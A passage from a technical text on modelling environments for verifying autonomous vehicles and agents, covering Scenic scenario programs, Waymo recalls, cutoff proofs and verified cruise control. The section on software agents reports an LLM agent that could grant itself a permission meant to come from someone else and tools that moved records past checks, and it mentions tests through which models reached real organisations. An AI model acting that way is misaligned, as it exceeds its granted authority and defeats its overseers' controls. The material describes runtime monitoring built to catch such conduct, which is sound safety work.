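The formula assumes that d and t together determine the run. In the smaller model they do not, because a car that does not brake may or may not hit the obstacle. Damm and Finkbeiner therefore consider all refinements of a model, meaning more detailed models that settle its open choices one way or another. They call a world model optimal if one strategy remains dominant in every refinement that leaves no choices open, so that adding detail cannot lead to a better strategy. The model without lanes fails this test because a refinement can put the obstacle in either lane. They also give a more lenient definition of dominance for models with open choices, which in effect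 compares each run of t with the worst run of s. Taken literally, this definition makes braking at a warning dominant even without lanes, so their conclusion about the example depends on the test over refinements.

Damm and Finkbeiner prove that a program can decide whether a model is optimal and, if it is, construct a dominant strategy. The program needs more computation than ordinary verification because it has to compare a strategy with every alternative. They report no experiments.

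The result gives "relevant" a precise meaning, which answers part of Marko and colleagues' objection. A variable is relevant if knowing its value would change the best action, as with an obstacle's lane but not its colour. Relevance does not depend on whether the car can observe the variable, and a system that receives the warning does not need to detect the obstacle directly. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) extends the idea to a vehicle that does not know which of several situations it is in. The vehicle chooses an action from a strategy that is dominant in every situation its current beliefs allow. In one example, the strategy is to turn off if another road user is hasty and drive straight on if that road user is slow, which requires the model to include a variable for haste.

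However, a refinement can only narrow what the original model allows. In both of Damm and Finkbeiner's models, the car reaches the unsafe state only after a warning. A mattress that the sensor misses would cause a crash without a warning, so no refinement includes that crash, and the model would still pass the test for optimality. Damm and Finkbeiner write that their method lets designers ensure that no objective fails because the model considers too few phenomena. This is true only if the first, crude model already over-approximates the road, which their algorithm cannot check.

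### School buses in Austin

On December 10, 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo reported a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but in certain circumstances would drive on while the bus was still signaling. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

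The cars stopped for the bus, so the model was not missing an object. It more likely lacked a behaviour, in which the bus keeps signalling when the car has some reason to move. This is an inference, because a recall filing describes what the cars did, not how their designers modelled buses.

A verifier could have missed the defect if either Φ or the environment model was incomplete. A car that passes the bus without touching anyone satisfies the collision formula from the overtaking example, so Φ would also need to require the car to remain stopped while the bus is signalling, as Texas law does. The environment model would need a variable for the signal, with no fixed limit on how long it stays on. If the modeller assumed that every bus signals for 20 seconds, a car that always drives on after 25 seconds would pass verification. With an arbitrary duration, the verifier would find a run in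 which the signal lasts 26 seconds and the car drives on too early.

The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district asked the company to stop driving at the times when pupils are usually picked up and dropped off. In effect, it was asking for a smaller ODD. A time limit, which a car can check with a clock, would keep the cars away from most school buses without requiring a better model of the buses.

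Waymo changed the software, and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* lists the affected versions as those from the August 20, 2025 release up to, but not including, the November 5 release. Five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo reassured the district about software updates in a November 5 letter, so either the update reached some cars late or it did not fully solve the problem. The NTSB is also investigating an incident in Austin on January 12, a month after the recall filing, and has not yet determined the probable cause.

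### A flooded lane on a fast road

Waymo filed another recall on May 6, 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on higher-speed roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. All the affected vehicles had already received an interim remedy.

The software could detect the water and had a response to it, so the gap seems to have been the combination of standing water and a high speed limit. A modeller who goes through the ODD entry by entry will find both conditions but may never consider them together. An ODD with 30 entries has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Marko and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to test every combination of conditions, so engineers concentrate on typical ones, which do not include a flooded fast road.

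An engineer also cannot always work out the right response to a combination of conditions from the responses to each one alone. Stopping in front of deep water carries little risk on a quiet street, but on a fast road a stationary car risks being hit from behind, and the designer has to weigh that against driving into the water. By Damm and Finkbeiner's criterion, the model should include such a pair as its own case, because each condition changes the best action under the other.

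### A software agent and what its tools can reach

A software agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to call, for instance to read a file, send a message or book transport. Its interface looks much like a device driver's, since calls to each tool have a fixed format, and a verifier could replace the tools with stubs.

This would be enough for rules about the order of calls, like the rule for the spin lock. But many properties that people want from an agent concern the effects of its calls, such as who ends up with a patient's medical record. The recipient of a message may forward it to anyone, even though the message's format is fixed. A tool that opens web pages or runs commands can affect any system that the machine can reach, and nobody has a list of those systems.

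Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, model such a world for agents that support military staff, for example in planning medical evacuations. Everything that happens becomes an event of the form

e = ⟨τ, α, κ, ι, a, λ⟩,

where τ is the time, α the actor, κ the kind of event (a tool call, a tool's result, an observation or a user's message), ι the tool, a its arguments and λ a set of labels for the content, such as "contains patient data". The events change a simulated state, which holds the location of each record, the permissions granted so far, the planned routes, and a graph of places and computer systems. An edge between two computer systems costs 0 if they belong to the same group of authorised users and 1 if they do not, so a program can calculate whether a record could leave its group.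 Opening a data channel adds an edge.

Before the agent's call takes effect, a program applies it to a copy of this state and checks the result against the rules. It carries out the call only if the result breaks none of them. The state is necessary because violations often result from a combination of calls. In the team's main example, the agent makes four calls that would each be permissible alone: it requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list's free text to mention ammunition, and sends the aircraft across.

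Kekatos and colleagues simulated 400 missions with a scripted planner that had no access to the rules. The planner reached a forbidden state in 77% of missions without the checks and in none with them, but the checks also reduced the share of missions in which it delivered the record from 100% to 85%. These results come from a simulated world whose designers also wrote the rules and the missions. Kekatos and colleagues say their claim does not extend to actions that bypass the interface or to changes in the world that the interface cannot observe.

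They also found gaps inside the simulation. Three tools, which created, copied or summarised records, could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the location check. The agent could also grant itself a permission that was supposed to come from someone else. The rules were correct in both cases, but the model of what the tools could do was incomplete. The team discovered the three unchecked tools one at a time, each by a separate accident, and then wrote a test that tries every tool somebody has listed as able to place a record. Listing every such tool is feasible for a simulation with few tools, but much less so for an agent with a general-purpose command line.

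In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models reach real organisations. The tests relied on the assumption that the environment was closed. As an ODD entry, this would be "no call reaches a system outside the test". Like "no roadworks on the loop", it is a claim that something is absent. An agent may be unable to check it, because a real organisation's computer and a simulated one can return the same kinds of answer through the same tool. The people who run the test have more control over the environment than a shuttle operator, who cannot keep every pedestrian off the road. They can cut the connection to the outside and check that it is cut before they start the agent.

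## Writing scenarios as probabilistic programs

A shuttle's operational design domain can include parked cars on its route, but anyone who wants to test the shuttle or prove something about it must also specify where the cars are parked, at what angle, and how often one pulls out.

Engineers can list test cases, such as a car parked 1.2 metres to the side and 4 metres ahead. They can repeat each case exactly, but it covers only one arrangement, and a controller that passes it may fail when the car is half a metre further on. If the model lets the parked car do anything, as the kernel stubs do, every shuttle that moves fails. Unstructured random placement is not much use either, because a dozen cars placed uniformly at random will face sideways or overlap, as Fremont, Yue and colleagues point out in *Scenic* (2019).

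A probability distribution over scenes can supply as many different test cases as anyone has time to run, and it can favour arrangements that make sense. It also permits a weaker claim than "every run satisfies Φ", namely

P(a run of S ∥ E satisfies Φ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small number that the designers have agreed to accept. A driver who swerves into the shuttle's side then counts in proportion to how often drivers do that, and no longer refutes every design alone.

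Scenic, the language that gave the 2019 paper its title, is a notation for such distributions. A Scenic program makes random choices and constrains the results. The first version described only single scenes. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) added behaviour over time in *Scenic*, an extended version of the 2019 paper.

### A parked car in five steps

The shortest useful program (in the 2020 syntax) puts one car on a road and another somewhere in its view:

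```
model scenic.domains.driving.model
ego = Car
Car
```

The first line loads a library for driving, which contains the road map and the definition of a car. The name `ego` marks the vehicle under test. The program doesn't specify a position for either car, so each takes the default for its class, which is a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic there.

To get a badly parked car, the writer replaces the last line:

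```
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(-1, 1) * Range(10, 30) deg
parked = Car left of spot by 0.4,
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection
```

Scenic picks a random point on the stretch of kerb that the ego car can see, and places the parked car 0.4 metres to the left of it, turned 10 to 30 degrees one way or the other. The 0.4 metres are measured to the side of the car, so the position of its centre depends on the car's width, which depends on its randomly chosen model. Scenic works out the order in which to set these properties, and reports an error if the description is circular.

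A hard constraint keeps the parked car from starting too close:

```
require (distance to parked) > 10
```

Scenic discards every scene that breaks this rule. By default, it also requires all objects to lie inside the mapped area, not overlap, and be visible from the ego car.

A soft constraint has to hold only some of the time:

```
require[0.9] (distance to parked) < 20
```

Fremont and colleagues define this as a hard constraint that applies with probability 0.9, and say that the condition will therefore hold in at least 90% of scenes. Whether it does depends on a detail of the sampling. Suppose the road is straight and the ego car sees 50 metres of kerb ahead. The hard constraint leaves the stretch from 10 to 50 metres, and a quarter of that lies within 20 metres. If Scenic decides once whether the soft constraint applies to a scene, and then redraws until the scene passes, the share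 is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 92.5%. But the written definition discards failing runs and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Under that rule, attempts to which the constraint applied drop out more often than the others. With p for the stated probability and q for the share before the constraint, the result is

q / (1 − p + pq) = 0.25 / 0.325 ≈ 77%.

Anyone who relies on the stated percentage should count it in a batch of generated scenes.

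The last step makes the parked car pull out as the ego car approaches:

```
behavior PullOut():
    trigger = Range(5, 10)
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Object) < 3:
        take SetBrakeAction(1)
```

The writer attaches this to the car by adding `with behavior PullOut` to its description. When the simulation starts, Scenic draws a trigger distance between 5 and 10 metres. The car does nothing until the ego car is that close, and then drives off along the lane. At every time step Scenic checks the condition after `interrupt when`. If any object is within 3 metres, Scenic suspends lane following, makes the car brake fully for one step, and then resumes lane following where it left off. A writer can thus add a complication to an existing behaviour in two lines, without changing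 the library's lane-following code.

### What distribution the program stands for

For a single scene s, let P₀(s) be the probability (or density) that the random choices alone give it, and let C be the set of scenes that satisfy every hard constraint. The program then stands for

P(s) = P₀(s) / P₀(C) if s is in C, and 0 otherwise.

If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5, x ends up uniform between 0.5 and 1.

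A constraint can also shift quantities that do not appear in it. Suppose a writer makes 20% of the parked vehicles buses, and a bus fits into only half of the randomly chosen places while a car fits everywhere. Scenic's built-in rule against overlaps then rejects half of the buses, so their share among the accepted scenes falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. A writer who took the 20% from a traffic count would get no warning that the scenes no longer match it.

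A program with behaviours defines a distribution over pairs of a starting scene and a policy, which is a rule that picks the agents' next actions from everything that has happened so far. A simulator then computes the objects' paths from those actions, so the environment model E consists of both the program and the simulator.

Constraints can also cover a whole run. `require always` requires a condition to hold at every step, `require eventually` requires it to hold at some step, and Scenic discards simulations that violate the condition. This is risky when the condition refers to the system under test. For example, `require eventually ego in intersection` keeps only runs in which the ego car reaches the intersection. If it hits a parked car on the way and the simulation ends there, Scenic discards the run and the statistics omit the crash. It is therefore safer to constrain the other agents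 and use Φ to evaluate the ego car's behavior.

### Numbers nobody has measured

`Range(5, 10)` makes values from 5 to 6 exactly as likely as values from 9 to 10, which is a stronger assumption than that the value lies somewhere between 5 and 10. For the distance between parked cars and the kerb, a team can replace this guess with an afternoon's tape-measure readings. But nobody can measure how often drivers pull out in front of an automated shuttle before the shuttle is on the road.

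Probabilities suit the first kind of quantity and free choice suits the second. Let u be the freely chosen values, and let p(u) be the probability of a violation once u is fixed. The designers then have to show that p(u) ≤ ε for every u. Suppose a shuttle violates Φ in 1% of dry scenes and 6% of wet ones. A writer who guesses that 10% of days are wet gets an overall rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%. Without that guess, the only defensible figure is 6%, which also holds in a month when most days are wet.

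A Scenic program can choose some values at random and leave others open. In an example program from *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), the program picks the intersection at random but sets the other car's target speed to `VerifaiRange(7, 10)`. This gives the limits and leaves the value to an outside tool, which can search for violations. A search tries only some of the values, so the highest violation rate it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. If a verifier ignores the probabilities and keeps only the set of scenes and actions that the program allows, the problem is again the ordinary one of whether every run satisfies Φ.

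### Throwing scenes away, and throwing away fewer

Scenic uses rejection sampling. It makes all the random choices, checks the constraints, and starts again if any constraint fails. If a fraction *a* of attempts pass, each accepted scene takes 1/*a* attempts on average. If a program's constraints can't all be satisfied at once, the sampler never stops. Fremont and colleagues found that all the reasonable programs they tried needed at most several hundred attempts per scene, which took a few seconds.

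Pruning removes starting positions that provably cannot lead to an accepted scene. A car 2 metres wide that must lie wholly on the road cannot have its centre within 1 metre of either edge, which rules out a quarter of the positions on a road 8 metres wide. This makes little difference for one car, but if Scenic places twelve cars independently, all twelve fit in only 0.75¹² of attempts, about 3%, so a scene takes an average of about 32 attempts. After pruning, every attempt passes this test, though overlaps between the cars still cause rejections.

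In general, if pruning removes a share r of the attempts and none of them could have passed, the acceptance rate rises from a to

a / (1 − r).

The accepted scenes keep the same distribution, because Scenic would have rejected everything it removed.

The formula matters more for dynamic scenarios, where a failed attempt can waste a whole simulation. Suppose a car starts at a random point on a 600-metre road and has to reach the junction at the end within 10 seconds at no more than 12 m/s. It must start within 120 metres of the junction, so pruning removes 80% of the positions. If 10% of runs passed before pruning, 50% will pass afterwards. One simulation with its evaluation took about 20 seconds in the ScenicRules experiments, and at that speed an accepted run would take 40 seconds on average instead of 200.

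Scenic also prunes by direction. If two cars must face each other within 50 metres, Scenic keeps only stretches of road that have another stretch within that distance running in a suitably opposite direction. Fremont and colleagues report that pruning could cut the number of samples needed by a factor of three or more.

### Cars that hide other cars

The main experiment in both Scenic papers concerns SqueezeDet, a neural network for self-driving cars that draws boxes around the cars in an image. Its precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, and its recall is the share of the cars that it finds.

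As a baseline, Fremont and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 images from an existing dataset, *Driving in the Matrix*. Its makers had let the computer-controlled driver of the video game Grand Theft Auto V roam about, and had taken screenshots at intervals. Fremont and colleagues then wrote a Scenic program of a few lines for a case they expected to be hard. It places one car 4 to 10 metres behind another, as seen from the camera, and shifts it 1.25 to 2.75 metres to one side so that part of it still shows. They replaced a random 5% of the training images, 250 in all, with images from this program, and retrained. The results are averages over eight training runs, in per cent:

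| Training images | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline only | baseline images | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 |
| 5% overlapping cars | baseline images | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |
| baseline only | overlapping cars | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
| 5% overlapping cars | overlapping cars | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6 points, and nothing got worse on the ordinary images. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the eight runs, the gain in precision is about two and a half standard errors and the gain in recall is about one. The gain in recall could therefore easily be chance.

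The same program also produced both the 250 new training images and the overlapping test set, while the baseline images came from elsewhere, so the network may have learned something about hidden cars or may just have got used to that program's images. A second experiment in the 2019 paper addresses this by generating both sets of training images with Scenic, one from a general program for two-car scenes and one from the program for overlapping cars. As the share of overlapping images in training increased from 0 to 10, 20 and 30%, recall on overlapping cars rose from 82.1% to 86.9%, 89.7% and 90.1%. Results on ordinary two-car scenes stayed about the same. The second experiment is better evidence, though all its images still come from a video game.

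A mixture with 20% overlapping cars may be good for training, but the 20% is not an estimate of how often cars hide one another on a road. A failure rate measured on that mixture is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate in traffic. Scenic uses the same notation for probabilities chosen for training and probabilities meant to match real traffic, so someone who finds an old program in a repository may not be able to tell which kind it contains.

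Another experiment shows the advantage of a program over a list of test cases. The network had mistaken one car, seen from behind, for three. Fremont and colleagues turned that scene into a program and varied one aspect at a time, with 150 images for each variant. Precision stayed low, at 50.5%, when only the background changed, but was 80.3% with other car models and colours. Further variants suggested that the network had trouble with cars close to the camera. The team replaced 10% of a 4,000-image training set with images of close cars, and precision on the general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failing image instead, the usual remedy, lowered precision to 78.7%.

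### Can the number of objects be random?

In the 2019 language, an `if` or a loop may not depend on a random value, which helps make the pruning possible. A program can create five cars in a loop, but the writer has to set that number in advance. For general training images of one to four cars, Fremont and colleagues wrote a separate program for each number of cars and drew 1,000 images from each.

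The 2020 version keeps this rule for the starting scene and lifts it inside behaviours, which is why the loop in `PullOut` may depend on a random trigger distance. It also introduces scenarios that start other scenarios while the simulation is running, and each of these can create objects of its own. The line

```
do choose RedLightRunner, Jaywalker, ParkedCar
```

picks at random one of the three that make sense at the current place. A loop can also add a new parked car each time the ego car has passed the previous one by 10 metres. The total then has no limit in the program, and it depends on how far the ego car gets. So a dynamic scenario can have a random number of objects over its whole length, while its first scene has a fixed number. Objects that appear halfway through need some care, and a footnote in the paper suggests requiring that they start out of the ego car's sight, since real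 cars do not materialise on the road. Other probabilistic languages allow an unknown number of objects from the outset.

The classes are fixed in both versions. Scenic can choose among the video game's 13 car models, and its `mutate` statement adds random noise to positions and headings. But if no mattress class exists, the program gives mattresses a probability of zero.

Adding a class takes little code:

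```
class Debris:
    width: Range(0.3, 2)
    length: Range(0.3, 2)
```

Each piece of debris gets its own random size, so this amounts to the catch-all class for unknown objects, with the same drawbacks. Somebody chose the size limits, and a 4-metre ladder falls outside them. The simulator also needs a 3D model of the object that the simulated cameras can see and the wheels can hit, and building one takes longer than writing three lines of Scenic.

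The map is part of the model too. The video game supplies no usable road map, so Fremont and colleagues extracted one from an overhead picture of the game world. Errors in this map put cars on pavements or central reservations in some scenes, and the team had to remove those images by hand.

Other scenario languages differ from Scenic mostly in how they treat probability. Fremont and colleagues compare Scenic with Paracosm, which has no probability distributions or declared constraints, and with M-SDL, a language from Foretellix in which constraints are central and distributions optional. M-SDL later became a starting point for the newer of two formats in OpenSCENARIO, the car industry's standard for exchanging scenarios between tools. The older format, in XML, mainly describes concrete manoeuvres step by step. A constraint language suits an engineer who wants to state which scenarios are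 permitted, while Scenic also lets the engineer say how likely they are. Both approaches produce only objects that the writer or the library has defined.

### A million combinations of two kinds of agent

ScenicRules is a benchmark that uses Scenic programs to test driving software against 19 rules, such as avoiding collisions, staying in the lane and not braking sharply. It ranks the rules because a car sometimes has to break one to follow another. On a public dataset of human judgements about pairs of trajectories, the ranking matched people's preference in 80.9% of pairs. Individual annotators agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

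Most of the scenarios come from a generator. Its user specifies what the ego car is doing and, for each other agent, a type, a manoeuvre and a position relative to the ego car. With up to three other agents, there are over a million combinations. Chang and colleagues used only two smaller families, one with two other vehicles (1,616 combinations) and one that adds a pedestrian (3,232), and chose 100 programs from each.

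The selection method represents each combination as a list of attributes, for example "ego turns right; first car ahead, going straight; second car in the faster lane, turning left". The distance between two combinations is the number of attributes in which they differ. The method repeatedly adds the combination farthest from everything chosen so far. When it stopped, every combination in both families was within distance 2 of a chosen one.

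Chang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the selection is representative. The standard is fairly loose, because two attributes can change a scene completely. If the ego car turns left instead of going straight, and an oncoming car goes straight instead of turning, that changes who has to give way. Each program does contain considerable variety, however. In one program, the ego car crosses a junction while an oncoming car turns left. In one sample from that program, the ego car fails to yield and collides, and in another it swerves out of the way and leaves the drivable area.

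Chang and colleagues ran two simple driving programs, a rule-based planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, through all the scenarios with 30 parameter settings each. The programs broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of the samples. Passing another car with too small a gap counts as breaking a rule, so these figures are not crash rates.

The generator has two types of agent, car and pedestrian, and all million combinations it produces are new arrangements of these two. This helps find neglected combinations, such as the flooded lane on a fast road in Waymo's recall, if somebody adds water and speed limits to the list of attributes. The generator cannot produce a kind of object that isn't on the list.

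### Programs drafted by a language model

The other 27 scenarios in ScenicRules are near-accidents based on real events. Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Chang and colleagues condensed such reports into a paragraph each and used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write the Scenic programs. The prompt explained the structure of a program, listed the main commands and built-in behaviours, and gave a few worked examples. An earlier tool, ScenicNL (2024), does the same task in more stages, with repeated feedback to the model.

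A draft took about 30 seconds, "typically requiring only minor human refinement". Errors remained, mainly where the agents' positions or behaviour were complicated. "Typically" is an impression rather than a success rate, and a meaningful rate would have to separate syntax errors from errors in the scenario itself. A syntax error stops the program from running, so somebody notices it, but a program that puts the other car in the wrong lane still runs and describes a different accident, which a person can discover only by comparing the program with the report.

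The near-accident programs were harder than the generated ones in some cases and easier in others. The benchmark scores each run from 0 (no rule broken) to 1 (all broken), giving more weight to more important rules. In scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based planner averaged 0.127 on the generated programs and 0.470 on the near-accidents. In scenarios with them, the learned policy averaged 0.161 on the generated programs and 0.105 on the near-accidents. A situation in which one company's car crashed in California is not necessarily difficult for a different driving program in a simulator.

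Collision reports have an advantage over the generator as a source of new kinds of object, because the benchmark's designers do not choose the reports' content. If a car hits something that nobody had thought of, the report will probably name it, but the object may be lost when the language model translates the report into a program. The model can use the classes in the driving library or write a new class, but the simulator may have no body for a new class. If a report mentions a sofa and the library has no sofa, a draft that runs may well contain a parked car instead. The person who checks the draft should therefore look for nouns in the report that have no counterpart in the program, and add them to the library. This extends the list of kinds to include things that vehicles have already hit.

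## Letting the number of agents vary

There may be three or thirty pedestrians waiting at a crossing. A Scenic program would have to fix the number for its first scene, but a single proof can sometimes cover every number.

### Every n at once

Let U be the model of one agent, and Uⁿ the system of n copies running side by side. Parameterised verification asks whether

Uⁿ ⊨ Φ for every n ≥ 1.

The system under test can be one of the copies or an extra component beside them. A model checker can determine whether a property holds for n = 1, then for n = 2, and so on, but it can't cover every n this way. Success up to n = 100 does not by itself rule out a failure with 101 agents.

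No program can answer the question correctly for every U and Φ. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen published this result in 1986, and Apt recalls their paper in *Two three pages papers* (2012). *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* (Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, 2016) credits Suzuki with the first such result for identical processes in a ring, and explains how researchers usually prove such results.

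The proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose program can add one to a counter, subtract one, or check whether it is zero. Such a machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer can, and no program can determine, for every such machine, whether it halts. One process runs the machine's program and n others store the counters. For example, each of the n can hold a mark for each counter, and a counter's value is the number of processes holding its mark. A counter that starts at zero cannot exceed n within n steps, so n + 1 processes can reproduce the machine's first n steps.

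Now let Φ be "the machine does not halt". If the machine halts after 5,000 steps, Φ holds with 4,999 storage processes and fails with 5,000. If it never halts, Φ holds for every n. A program that could always decide whether Φ holds for every n could therefore always decide whether a machine halts, which is impossible.

This rules out a method that works for all systems, but methods may still exist for systems whose agents can affect each other only in certain ways.

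### A bridge for one vehicle

Some systems have a cutoff, a number c such that Φ holds for every n if it holds for every n up to c. A model checker then has only c systems to check.

*Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few* (Emerson and Kahlon, 2000) gives a small example that also works as a rule for a narrow bridge. Each vehicle is away from the bridge (state N), waiting (T) or on the bridge (C). It may start waiting or leave the bridge at any time, but it may enter the bridge only if every other vehicle is in N or T. Φ requires that two vehicles are never on the bridge together.

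Two vehicles have nine combinations of states, and all are reachable except the one with both on the bridge. To reach that one, the second vehicle would have to drive on while the first was still on the bridge, which is not allowed. So Φ holds for n = 2.

Suppose that 50 vehicles could produce a run that ends with vehicles 7 and 31 both on the bridge. Whenever vehicle 7 drove on, all 49 others were off the bridge, including vehicle 31, so the move is still legal without the other 48 vehicles. The same is true of vehicle 31's moves. Deleting the 48 vehicles therefore leaves a run of the two-vehicle system that ends with both on the bridge. No such run exists, so the cutoff is 2.

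The model makes the simplifying assumption that vehicles move one at a time, and that each checks the others and drives onto the bridge in a single step. Two real vehicles could both see an empty bridge and set off together. A proof for every n does not rule this out, because the model already omits this possibility with two vehicles.

The deletion argument works because "every other vehicle is off the bridge" stays true when vehicles disappear. It does not work for rules like "drive on if some other vehicle is waiting", whose condition can become false when a vehicle is deleted. For these rules, Emerson and Kahlon found a cutoff of |Q| + 2, where |Q| is the number of states of one agent. If an agent has 20 states, the check must cover up to 22 agents, which have 20²² (about 4 × 10²⁸) combinations of states, far too many to search one by one. For properties that must hold in every run, they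 found a shortcut that reduces the check to one or two agents.

Small changes can make the problem undecidable again, such as letting agents use both "every other" and "some other" rules, according to the survey by Bloem and colleagues. Agents that pass a token around a ring have cutoffs between 2 and 5, whatever program each agent runs, but only if the token carries no data. An engineer with a new kind of system may therefore not find a theorem that fits it. In *All for the Price of Few*, Abdulla, Haziza and Holík (2013) present a method that looks for the cutoff during verification instead of requiring a proof of one beforehand.

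Agents can also join and leave while the system is running. Researchers call this an open multi-agent system, and Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues studied how to verify such systems in 2019. The bridge proof already covers this case. A vehicle in state N has no effect on the others, so we can treat it as absent until it joins by moving from N to T. Any violation of Φ would occur after finitely many steps and involve finitely many vehicles, so the proof for every n also applies when new vehicles keep joining without limit. Joining is harder to handle when it affects the agents already there, as when a car pulls in between two others on a motorway.

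### One formula for all the cars

Cars on a motorway have positions and speeds that vary continuously, so nobody can list their states as for the bridge. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, use a quantified hybrid model. "Hybrid" means that it combines continuous motion with separate decisions to brake or accelerate, and "quantified" means that one formula ranges over all the cars. Car i has position x(i), speed v(i) and acceleration a(i), and the line

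∀i : C  x′(i) = v(i), v′(i) = a(i)

moves every car in the set C at the same time, however many there are. The prime stands for the rate of change.

Loos and colleagues start with two cars, a follower f and a leader ℓ. When a car brakes in an emergency, it slows down at a rate between b and B. It accelerates at A at most, and needs at most ε seconds to react. The follower is safely behind the leader if it is behind it and

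x_f + v_f²/2b < x_ℓ + v_ℓ²/2B.

The left side is where the follower stops if its brakes are as weak as the model allows, and the right side is where the leader stops if it brakes as hard as possible. The follower may choose its acceleration freely only if this condition would still hold after ε seconds at full acceleration. Otherwise it has to brake, or stay where it is if it has already stopped.

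Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 seconds. In half a second at full acceleration, the follower covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s, then needs another 96.1 metres to stop. The leader can stop in 56.25 metres. The follower must therefore brake whenever the gap is 55.1 metres or less. If all cars braked at exactly 8 m/s², a gap of just over 19 metres would be enough, so most of the 55.1 metres is needed because nobody knows how well the other car brakes.

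Loos and colleagues proved the two-car case with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, and then extended it to any number of cars. Each car reacts only to the one directly ahead, so delays might be expected to add up along a line of cars until one of them crashes. The safety condition prevents this because it carries over from car to car. If i is safely behind j, and j is safely behind k, then

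x_i + v_i²/2b < x_j + v_j²/2B ≤ x_j + v_j²/2b < x_k + v_k²/2B.

The middle step holds because B is at least as large as b. So i is also safely behind k, and repeating the argument shows that i is safely behind every car ahead of it.

To let cars come and go, the model gives each car a bit that records whether it exists on the lane. A car may disappear at any time, since the car behind it is already safely behind the car ahead of it. A car may appear at any position and speed, as long as it is safely behind the car ahead and the car behind is safely behind it. To change lanes, a car appears on the new lane, exists on both for a while, then disappears from the old one. The final theorem states that no cars collide, for any number of cars on any number of lanes.

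The rule for appearing lets a car enter only where there is already enough room, which also avoids a conflict between lane changes. If merging cars could ask their neighbours to make room, a car between two merging cars might receive requests to speed up and to slow down at the same time.

If somebody replaces the controller, only the two-car proof has to be redone, but that still takes skilled work. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) explains that no program can prove or refute safety for every controller and every equation of motion, so developers combine manual effort with automatic heuristics. *Distributed Theorem Proving for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (Renshaw, Loos and Platzer) adds that the calculations with real numbers in such proofs can take an enormous amount of computation.

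### What the proof requires of each car

The theorem covers any number of cars, but only cars that meet these conditions:

| Condition on every car | How it could fail on a road |
|---|---|
| can brake at b or more, and never slows faster than B | the car ahead hits a barrier and stops within a few metres |
| never accelerates faster than A | a sports car joins the lane |
| receives new data and reacts within ε seconds | a radio message gets lost |
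| changes its acceleration instantly once it has decided to | brakes take a few tenths of a second to build up pressure |
| has exact data on the distance and speeds | a distance sensor is half a metre out |
| knows which car is directly ahead | a motorcycle rides between two lanes |
| obeys the distance rule | a human driver follows too closely |
| starts safely behind the car ahead | traffic is already too dense when the system is switched on |
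| enters a lane only with a safe gap in front and behind | a driver cuts in |
| drives forwards on a straight lane | the road bends, or a lorry rolls back on a hill |

The model also treats cars as points, which is easy to correct by adding their length. Loos and colleagues leave sensor errors, curved lanes and imperfectly synchronised clocks and sensors to future work.

A manufacturer can test its own car's brakes and reaction time, but the conditions on entering a lane and keeping a distance also apply to cars it does not control. With the numbers above and all cars at 30 m/s, a car may enter a lane only if it has more than 33.75 metres free ahead of it and as much behind, or more than 67.5 metres in total. The controller stops braking once the gap reaches 55 metres, so in dense traffic a merging driver will often find no gap that is long enough. Human drivers would merge anyway, so the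 theorem applies only to a motorway on which every car cooperates.

Treating the mattress that falls off a roof rack as a car with speed zero doesn't help, because the entry condition excludes all the runs that matter, which are those where the mattress lands too close in front of a car.

The reaction time ε involves a trade-off, which Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013) study in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*. If cars wait longer for radio updates, an update is more likely to arrive in time, but the cars cannot safely accelerate as hard. In the example above, raising ε from half a second to one second increases the required gap from 55 to 77 metres.

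### Seven agents on a laptop

*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) fixes the number of agents and includes much of the detail that the cruise-control proof leaves out. Verse is a tool in which users describe agents, maps and sensors in Python syntax. The agents can be cars or drones, the map can be an imported road map with bends, and the sensors can have errors up to a stated limit. Verse translates the description into a hybrid model and computes, for each time step in turn, a set that contains every state the agents could have reached. If the set never contains an unsafe state, the scenario is safe for the period the computation covers.

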